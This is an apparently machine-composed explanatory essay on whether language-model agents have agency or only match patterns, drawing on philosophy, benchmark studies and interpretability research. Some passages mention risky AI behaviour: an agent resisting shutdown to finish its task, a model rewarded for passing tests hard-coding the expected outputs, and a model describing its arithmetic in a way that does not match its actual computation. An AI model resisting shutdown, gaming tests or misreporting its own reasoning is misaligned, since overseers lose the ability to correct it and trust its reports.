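# Do Language Models Have Agency or Only Match Patterns? The Arguments, the Tests and the Experience of Builders and Users

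## What the dispute is about and how a language model comes to act

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023 developers have also been connecting language models to tools such as web browsers and command lines, so that they can search for, order, write and repair things on a user's behalf. The industry calls the result an AI agent. Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent has agency, meaning a capacity to act for goals. Some think that at least some of these systems have goals and act on them. Others think that the systems only match patterns, producing output from regularities in their training, and that people talk of goals out of a habit carried over from dealing with one another.

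A programmer tells a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent reads the code, changes a line and runs the tests, which fail. It undoes the change and edits a different file, but two tests still fail. It searches for the error message, rewrites a function and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it writes a short note saying that it has fixed the bug. Two observers can agree about every command in the log and still disagree about why the agent kept trying. One says that it wanted the tests to pass and kept looking for a way. The other says that the model continued a familiar kind of text, since its training data contain many records of people debugging programs, in which another attempt usually follows a failed one.

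Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the same system often looks intelligent to one researcher and like a pattern-matching device to another. Researchers have no agreed way of settling the matter, partly because they use key words differently, especially "agency". The senses of "agency" are easier to separate once we know what happens inside the machine when the agent "tries again".

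### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the example of a model continuing the text "The cat sat on the". The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, such as "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To do this, it turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, so the numbers for "sat" come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token,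 and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The software that runs the model then has to pick a token. It could always take the most probable one, but usually it draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the draw to a roulette wheel with segments of different sizes. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the wheel favours the leading candidates:

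pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. If "mat" and "rug" were the only candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, "mat" would be drawn about 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Other settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. The software appends the drawn token to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

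The random draw explains why the same request can get different answers. It explains little about why the coding agent tries a sensible repair after a failed test. The agent does so because training led the model to give such repairs a high probability.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, developers give the network the beginning of an existing text and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. The error is usually calculated as −log P(correct token), so it is larger when the network gave that token less probability. An algorithm then slightly adjusts all the parameters, which are numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, a new network with random parameters might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple", and after enough corrections it continues it with "chess".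 GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

This stage rewards plausible continuation, not truth, helpfulness or finishing a job, but continuing text plausibly is demanding. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 takes some grasp of how to multiply. They also describe a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. To continue it well, a model needs some account of what David wants. By the same reasoning, predicting the next line of a debugging session takes some account of what the programmer is trying to achieve.

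In post-training, developers train the network on examples of good answers to requests. Then people, or other models, rate its answers, and the developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the network also generates many solutions, and the training procedure rewards those that are better than the rest, or the individual steps that a separate grading model marks as correct. This training pushes the network to get tasks right, which next-token prediction alone does not do.

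Millière and Buckner therefore warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because pretraining minimises prediction error, the finished model only predicts tokens. Their warning counters a quick argument against agency but doesn't show that models have it.

It is also unclear what would have the goals. A chat product presents the model with a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues treat the assistant as something like a character in a story. They argue that it makes sense to discuss the character's goals, even if it is risky to attribute goals to the network that generates it. They describe two pictures of the network. In one, it resembles a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. In the other, it resembles an operating system running a simulation,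 and any goals belong to the simulated character. They are unsure how far either picture holds. If the operating-system picture is right, the two observers are both giving fair descriptions, one of the network ("it continues a text") and the other of the character ("it wants the tests to pass").

### The loop that turns text into actions

So far the model has only produced text. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, turns the text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model continues the prompt with either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that displays a file. For a tool request, the harness runs the command,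 appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool request, which ends the turn.

In the debugging case, the line "two tests failed" becomes part of the text, which already contains the programmer's request and an abandoned repair. The model then computes how to continue that text. Its parameters do not change between calls, and it keeps no record of its own. Codex sends the whole history every time, and when the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

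Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and pursues his aim with the help of notes and photographs. They use the comparison to show how much the model lacks. But they also say that Leonard regains through his notes the agency he lost to amnesia, so the comparison leaves open whether a model together with its transcript should also be credited with agency.

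Some agents store more than a transcript. Those described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) keep files of beliefs, desires, plans and observations in plain English, and the surrounding program determines how the model uses each file to decide what to do. Naming a file "desires" does not show that the agent has desires, but on some theories, whether it does depends on the role the file plays.

Calling a language model an "agent" does not show that it has agency either. Traditional AI research uses the word for anything that perceives and acts on its environment, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that a thermostat would qualify. Engineers now tend to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They call a system more agentic if it works in a complicated environment with little supervision, and if the model, rather than a fixed script, determines what happens next.

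### Four senses of agency

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), whether "agent" is the wrong word for a system without intrinsic goals depends largely on how demanding one's notion of agency is. At least four notions are in use, and people who argue about "agency" often have different ones in mind.

The thinnest sense of agency is behaviour directed at a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, selecting among them, planning, learning when results differ from what was expected, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little of this agency, and so does a robot vacuum that learns the map of a room. A grain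 of sand in a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva. By this measure the coding agent ranks well above the vacuum, and someone who says the agent only continues text can accept this.

Saying that the agent *wanted* the tests to pass claims more, because wanting is a mental state, like believing or intending. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in calling it the standard view that an agent has such mental states and that they cause its actions. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have a perspective on what the world is like, goals, and plans for reaching those goals based on that perspective. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but they regard it as an open question whether the models are also disposed to act in a stable enough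 way. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a desire, but many do not require a brain. Christian List's definition, which Fourie reports, requires states that encode how things are, states that encode how the system would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List applies it to firms, courts and governments.

A system could pass that test even if all its goals came from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros reserve agency for systems whose goals and norms arise from their own activity. Their main example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. The bacterium constantly produces its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which gives it individuality. Because it can fall apart, some chemicals are good for it and others bad, which gives it norms. And it adjusts its exchange with the environment to those norms, which makes it the source of what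 it does. A language model does not sustain itself, its error function comes from outside, and nothing happens to it if the tests fail. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that it is not an agent, although they concede that feeding its output back into its input partly makes it the source of what it does.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a standard that does not require metabolism, only that the behaviour come from an objective that belongs to the system itself. This is hard to show. When a model deceives after a prompt has given it a reason to, the prompt and the training already account for the behaviour, and the paper identifies no experiment on deception that establishes anything further. This is a problem for anyone who argues from behaviour alone. But where a goal came from is a separate question from whose goal it is now. Most human goals came from evolution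 and upbringing, and few people conclude that humans have no goals of their own.

Moral responsibility has the most demanding requirements. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that blame presupposes an agent that commits itself to what it does and can answer for it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend meets this condition, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Commitment, on this account, requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and Keshet says the same of language models' output. Drawing tokens at random does not make a model responsible, in Keshet's view, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Keshet reaches the same conclusion about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on the grounds that they too select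 continuations statistically and do not weigh reasons as reasons.

The point about randomness is sound, but it applies only to the random draw, not to the computation that sets the odds. The contested question is whether that computation involves any grasp of meaning. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. A corporation can own property and be sued in its own name, and, as Chai and Railton note, the law does not first require it to have a unified psyche or moral emotions.

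None of the four amounts to intelligence, the ability to solve a wide range of problems. AlphaFold is very good at the hard problem of predicting protein structures, but such systems do not usually count as agents because they only predict. The sponge larva acts but can solve almost no problems. Chai and Railton still think that agency and intelligence tend to grow together, since acting and observing the result is a powerful way to learn.

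Consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something, is separate too. On List's account firms pursue goals, and hardly anyone supposes that a firm feels anything. Millière and Buckner hold that limited agency in a language model would not make it conscious, and they report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. But in a survey of US adults by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Neither opinion settles whether the coding agent was pursuing a goal. Moral responsibility comes closest to consciousness, at least on Keshet's account, which requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. Still, consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since a newborn feels pain but nobody holds it responsible for anything.

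### The takeover narrative and two questions

The dispute matters beyond philosophy largely because of the takeover narrative, the claim that AI systems may come to pursue goals of their own and take control from humans. That claim relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, an agent with a harmless task might resist being switched off because it could not then finish the task.

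Goldstein and Levinstein observe that much of this discussion assumes AI systems will have goals and a view of how to reach them, and that serious obstacles to either would complicate the discussion. One question, then, is in which of the four senses, if any, these systems have agency, and what in their behaviour or internal workings would show it. The other is what experience with them can show. Someone who has watched a coding agent repair a hundred programs and botch a few dozen more has learned something about it, but it is unclear how much of that bears on whether the agent has goals or on what its successors might do.

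## The argument that language models only match patterns

The observer who says that the coding agent only continued a familiar kind of text can draw on a well-known argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, were mainly warning about the costs of ever larger language models, such as biased training text and fluent output that readers would take for the words of a person. To explain why readers would make that mistake, they argued that nobody stands behind the words. A language model, they wrote, works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and they called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

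1. Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next.
2. The training data contain only linguistic form, that is, strings of characters, and patterns in form are enough for predicting more form.
3. Meaning requires something else. People communicate by intending to get something across and by working out what the other person has in mind. Training never gave the model a listener, or anything to get across.
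4. So the output expresses no meaning and no intention. Readers supply both, as they do with any text in a language they know.

They also cited experiments in which language models did well on tests of understanding by relying on accidental cues in the questions. When researchers removed the cues, the models no longer did well.

### How its defenders put it now

One objection to calling language models "stochastic parrots" is that they write new sentences, which parrots don't do. In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender replies that "stochastic" already covers this, because a model draws its output at random from a probability distribution and so can parrot without repeating text word for word. Bender now prefers to stress the verb "to parrot" rather than the bird, since real parrots surely have inner lives and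 language models, in Bender's view, have none. On this view, a model's output is true only by chance, because the model only computes a likely next word.

The premise about form has changed little. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) repeated that language models' only input is form, and gave an example of how much form leaves out. One person, wondering whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," says the first, and the second replies, "I didn't say that." The words are easy to understand, but the two still have to settle what the "yes" committed the speaker to, and they do so by reasoning about each other.

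Bender and Alexander Koller had made the same point in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns of their talk well enough to imitate one of them. One of the islanders then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't understand the description, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

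*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) concedes more and is therefore harder to answer. Salvaggio accepts that language models are useful but denies that they think. Salvaggio argues that testing them for outward signs of intelligence is circular, because engineers build them to produce those signs, and that we should say only that a model behaves as if it knew the law, not that it knows it. Salvaggio allows that this distinction makes little difference in programming, since code either runs or does not.

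The circularity objection works against tests of how human a conversation seems, but much less well against tests whose answers developers cannot fake by making the output sound right. Most of the evidence below comes from the second kind of test.

### Whether the objective fixes the mechanism

Nobody disputes that pretraining rewards likely text. The argument also depends on the claim that a system trained this way learns only which strings tend to follow others.

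In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly replies with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. We can ask of any information-processing system what problem it solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. The answers are largely independent. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but they use different procedures and parts. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes the problem on which developers train a language model but almost nothing about the procedure the model uses. Describing a river as "just gravity acting on water" is similarly true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

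Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world might be an efficient way to predict text. This shows only that training *could* produce more than statistics about strings, but they also describe a small experiment in which it did produce a general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 5 makes 3. At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on those too, because it had learned a general algorithm, and it then lost the parts that had stored the answers. The training task never changed, so nobody could have told from the task alone whether the network was memorising or using the algorithm.

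Their other replies seem weaker to the extent that they bypass Bender's premise. They object that the argument would also count against people, who learn a lot from statistical regularities, but this doesn't address Bender's claim that people always meet form together with meaning. They also cite abilities that nobody deliberately trained, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can often trace such abilities to the training data afterwards. For example, a model's plausible chess moves are less mysterious if it was trained on thousands of games.

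A defender might fall back on the claim that language models lack the kind of internal operations that make up reasoning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this claim needs its own support, whether or not the models work the way people do. The argument from training does not provide that support.

Post-training changes the first premise. Most language models in 2021 had only been pretrained. When developers reward a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, an output that resembles existing text but is wrong or doesn't work gets no reward. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal by Mollo and Millière that post-training, especially on human preferences, can also select a model's internal states for tracking the world, a function that next-token prediction does not obviously give them.

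However, rewarding a model for passing tests can encourage cheating as well as skill. The model might, for example, write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Bender could also reply that a test result reaches the model as one more string of characters. That is true, but this string depends on what happened when the program ran, so a model that produces the wrong kind of program receives a different one.

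### From no meaning to no aim

Philosophers disagree about whether text alone can give access to meaning. People can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because the name has reached them through a long chain of speakers. Some philosophers think that language models inherit words through the same kind of chain, and so can use them to refer to things. Critics object that a speaker must intend to use the name as others have used it, and whether a model can intend anything is disputed.

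Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they suggest that a capable enough listener could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also point out that many current models take images as well as text, so an argument that depends on text-only input applies to fewer and fewer systems.

Kelly rejects "pattern matching" as a description, but thinks that training preserves the patterns of language while losing the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can therefore write "as the trial showed" when there was no trial. This is a good reason to distrust a model's unsupported statements of fact. It is a weaker reason to distrust the coding agent's report that two tests failed, because that report is based on a test run the harness has just carried out.

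Even if the output is meaningless, that would not show that the system has no goals. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing the language. The words may mean nothing when that person says them, but the person still has beliefs and desires. Conversely, a library is full of meaningful text but has no goals.

The 2021 paper denies that language models have *communicative* intent, an intention to tell somebody something. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has no such intention either, yet Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, count the bacterium as an agent. When the coding agent edits a file and runs the tests again, the relevant question is whether it is pursuing a goal, and a theory of communication does not answer that.

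### Three things people call pattern matching

In everyday use, "it only matches patterns" can mean that a model recalls stored text, relies on shallow shortcuts, or applies a general procedure it has learned. We would expect the model to fail in different places in each case, for example on multiplications such as 347 × 28 = 9,716.

A system that only recalls stored text can answer 347 × 28 with 9,716 if that problem was in its training data. If 346 × 28, which is 9,688, was not in the data, the system gives no answer or repeats 9,716. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds whole conversations by looking up replies in a gigantic table. Millière and Buckner say that language models are not literally like this. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that was not in the training data.

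A system that relies on shortcuts might use the facts that 7 × 8 ends in 6 and that the answer must be somewhat below 350 × 30 = 10,500. It could then answer 9,816, which has the right length and last digit but a wrong digit in the middle. Such shortcuts work on many questions but fail when someone changes a feature that usually accompanies the right answer.

A general procedure for multiplying 347 by 28 calculates 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then adds them. It works equally well on 346 × 28 and on numbers nobody has multiplied before. Its errors come from slips in individual steps, so it fails more often on longer calculations. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and a single slip spoils the result, a calculation of 1,000 steps is right about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

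Long multiplication is also a pattern, and we say that a child who has learned it can multiply. Saying that a system "only" matches patterns is therefore fair if it recalls answers or takes shortcuts, but much less fair if it has learned the procedure. The more careful sceptics described by Millière and Buckner hold the intermediate view that language models do well on tasks close enough to their training examples and become unreliable further away. Researchers can test this when they control the training data. In one such experiment, models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still made the two agree in new sentences with many words in between. Recall does not easily explain this result, and neither does a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun. The result does not show that the same models are equally good at everything else, and one model may well recall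 some answers, take shortcuts to others and work out the rest.

### Reworded sums and taller towers

Two sets of tests from Apple researchers became the standard evidence for the sceptical side. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. They changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, and gave them to more than 20 models. A model that can do the reasoning should do equally well whether the question gives Sophie 31 blocks or Ravi 44.

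Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Some smaller models scored 12 to 15 percentage points higher on their best set of 100 questions than on their worst. Another test added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. These remarks lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from about 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, from about 95% to 77%. The weakest models lost up to 65 percentage points.

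Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, argued that chance would produce much of the variation between versions. The arithmetic supports them. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so a gap of 15 points between the best and worst of 50 sets is unremarkable. They also noted that the new versions tended to have larger numbers, which makes arithmetic errors more likely. The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are harder to explain in these ways. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on those questions, and a pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might subtract the kiwis too. But a fall of more than 30 points in a leading model of 2024 does look like reliance on a shortcut.

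*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take at least 31 and 10 take at least 1,023. Software checked each move. The paper compared models trained to reason at length, including a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size.

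Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that river-crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, which would suggest that Claude was relying on recall.

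Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models were reaching limits on the length of their output, that some of the river puzzles counted as failures had no solution, and that models unable to list every move for a 15-disk tower could write a short program that lists them. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results partly supported the reply. The models solved solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the task was split into smaller stages.

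The models' collapse on tall towers is weaker evidence than it looks that they lack a general procedure. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a system with a perfect method would still fail on a ten-disk tower nearly two times in three. But such slips do not explain why the models cut their reasoning short. A person who noticed the problem would probably write a program, as the models Lawsen tested did when asked.

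### What the proofs of 2026 rule out

These tests were run on models that are now old. School problems no longer separate the leading systems. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September models had reached 94% even on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Users still see models fail at much easier work, so high scores do not show that the models are reliable everywhere.

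Recall can explain a score on old problems, but it cannot explain the solution of an open one. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relates in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both add up n! products:

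det(A) = Σ_σ sgn(σ) · a₁,σ(1) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

perm(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

Here σ runs over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, and sgn(σ) is +1 or −1. The signs allow so much to cancel that the determinant takes only about n³ additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n.

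No text contained a proof of this, so the models did not recall one. They also did more than produce text that looks like mathematics, since both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every inference. Haphazardly stitching text together would not have worked either. With ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to write an argument of 1,000 tokens, too many to try blindly even with a checker. Something in the models must have guided the search very strongly. In a profile in TIME, Bender says that it would take magic for a system to learn anything its training data do not contain. This is still true in one sense, but a system that has learned how to draw conclusions can reach ones that nobody has written down.

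The models may have produced the proofs by combining known techniques, as human mathematicians also do. The proofs also provide little evidence for or against Bender's claim about meaning. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by applying rules to symbols, so formal mathematics is where one would most expect a system that had mastered only form to excel.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to AI-written mathematics on other grounds. They discuss 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which offer full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. They are worried about mathematicians' understanding. A proof that no human has digested may be of little use to the field, but that is not evidence about how the model found it.

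### Why skill is not yet agency

How a system produces its outputs and whether it has goals are separate questions, so evidence that a language model does more than recall is not evidence that it has goals. A pocket calculator multiplies 347 by 28 with a fully general procedure, without a stored answer or a shortcut, and nobody thinks it wants to get the answer right. Someone walking home along a memorised route relies on recall but still has a goal.

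Goldstein and Levinstein grant that language models have some picture of the world, partly because a small model tracked the board in the game of Othello. But a system with a good picture of its surroundings could still behave too erratically for us to credit it with desires. A prover that finds a proof one day may have no tendency to seek proofs, or anything else, the next. To say that the coding agent wanted the tests to pass, we would need to know that something in it represented passing tests as the result to bring about, and that this representation kept steering its behavior when circumstances changed.

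## What has been found inside the models

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can record every number it computes, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a person's brain. They can also change some of those numbers and run the model again with everything else unchanged. This lets them look directly for internal states that represent something and steer what the model does.

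### Probes and interventions

A model's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers produce. Researchers can test whether the activations contain some fact about the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that fact from the activations alone. They run many sentences through the model, store the activations, label each set with the right answer, train the probe on them, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can find more complicated patterns, but it may also compute more of the answer itself.

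A successful probe shows that a fact can be worked out from a model's activations, but not that the model itself works it out. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this problem using the board game Othello. A model's activations might preserve only the list of moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and reconstruct the board from the moves. The probe would then succeed even though the model had no representation of the board.

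Researchers edit the activations to find out whether the model uses a fact. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Suppose researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads "singular" instead of "plural". If "apple" becomes more likely, the model was probably using the information the probe found. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner cite a study of this kind, in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

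### Othello-GPT

The best-known study to use both methods is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a square can change colour many times during a game. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without the board or the rules.

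After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorization of past games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, this copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on about 47%, and the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when they applied it to a network with random parameters. The 26% figure matters most because a random network also preserves some information about the moves. If the probe had been reconstructing the board by itself, it should have done much better on that network.

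Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler form, which linear probes can read well if each disc is labelled "mine" or "the opponent's", depending on whose turn it is, instead of black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, even when the model stores the information.

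For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed one square in each, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the new board:

x′ ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. They repeated this in several layers, because later layers otherwise restored the old board. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they checked the model's top moves against the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as a mistake. The average was 2.68 mistakes per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the model's predictions cannot have come from memorizing what usually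 came next.

This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board and uses it to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar evidence of board tracking in seven language models they trained on the game. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled positions. It is less clear how far these findings apply to models trained on ordinary text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, since they allow some moves and forbid others, so a model of the board is still some way from a model of physical things and their causes.

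### A rhyme and a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's computations with 30 million "features", each usually active for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They traced which features strengthened which others, then tested the resulting diagrams by intervening on the original model.

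In one test, researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which suggests that it planned possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one at the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit". When they suppressed both and strengthened a feature for "green", the final word changed again, but this edit worked only at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they had injected 70% of the time. The features also affected earlier words in the line. For example, "like" came partly from the "rabbit" features, since a comparison is a natural way to get a rabbit into a line about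 hunger.

So the model sometimes plans, in the modest sense that a state representing a later word shapes the words leading up to it. The researchers found such a state in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the ones where it worked.

The same method showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group, working in parallel, used a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as a school textbook does. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations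 in its training data, separately from learning to add. So the coding agent's account of why it tried a particular repair may not describe how it chose that repair.

The method looks like a pair of shortcuts, but it gives the exact answer, and the model also uses parts of it for tasks that aren't explicit sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model was using a memorised table for more than one kind of task, so it is difficult to say whether it was recalling or reasoning, even when the circuit is visible.

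### The search for plans in other models

Claude's parameters are not public, so Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the rhyme plan in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines took the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models attended to the last word of the first line as they wrote instead of using the information at the line break.

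Other attempts also had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that editing the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported a replication in two small models. A correction in July 2026 stated that edits had no effect at the line break in either model but did have an effect at the last token before the rhyme word, when there is hardly anything left to plan.

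Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if it has an internal state that causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They don't count being able to read a future word from the activations as planning, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without having a plan. In their simplest test, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

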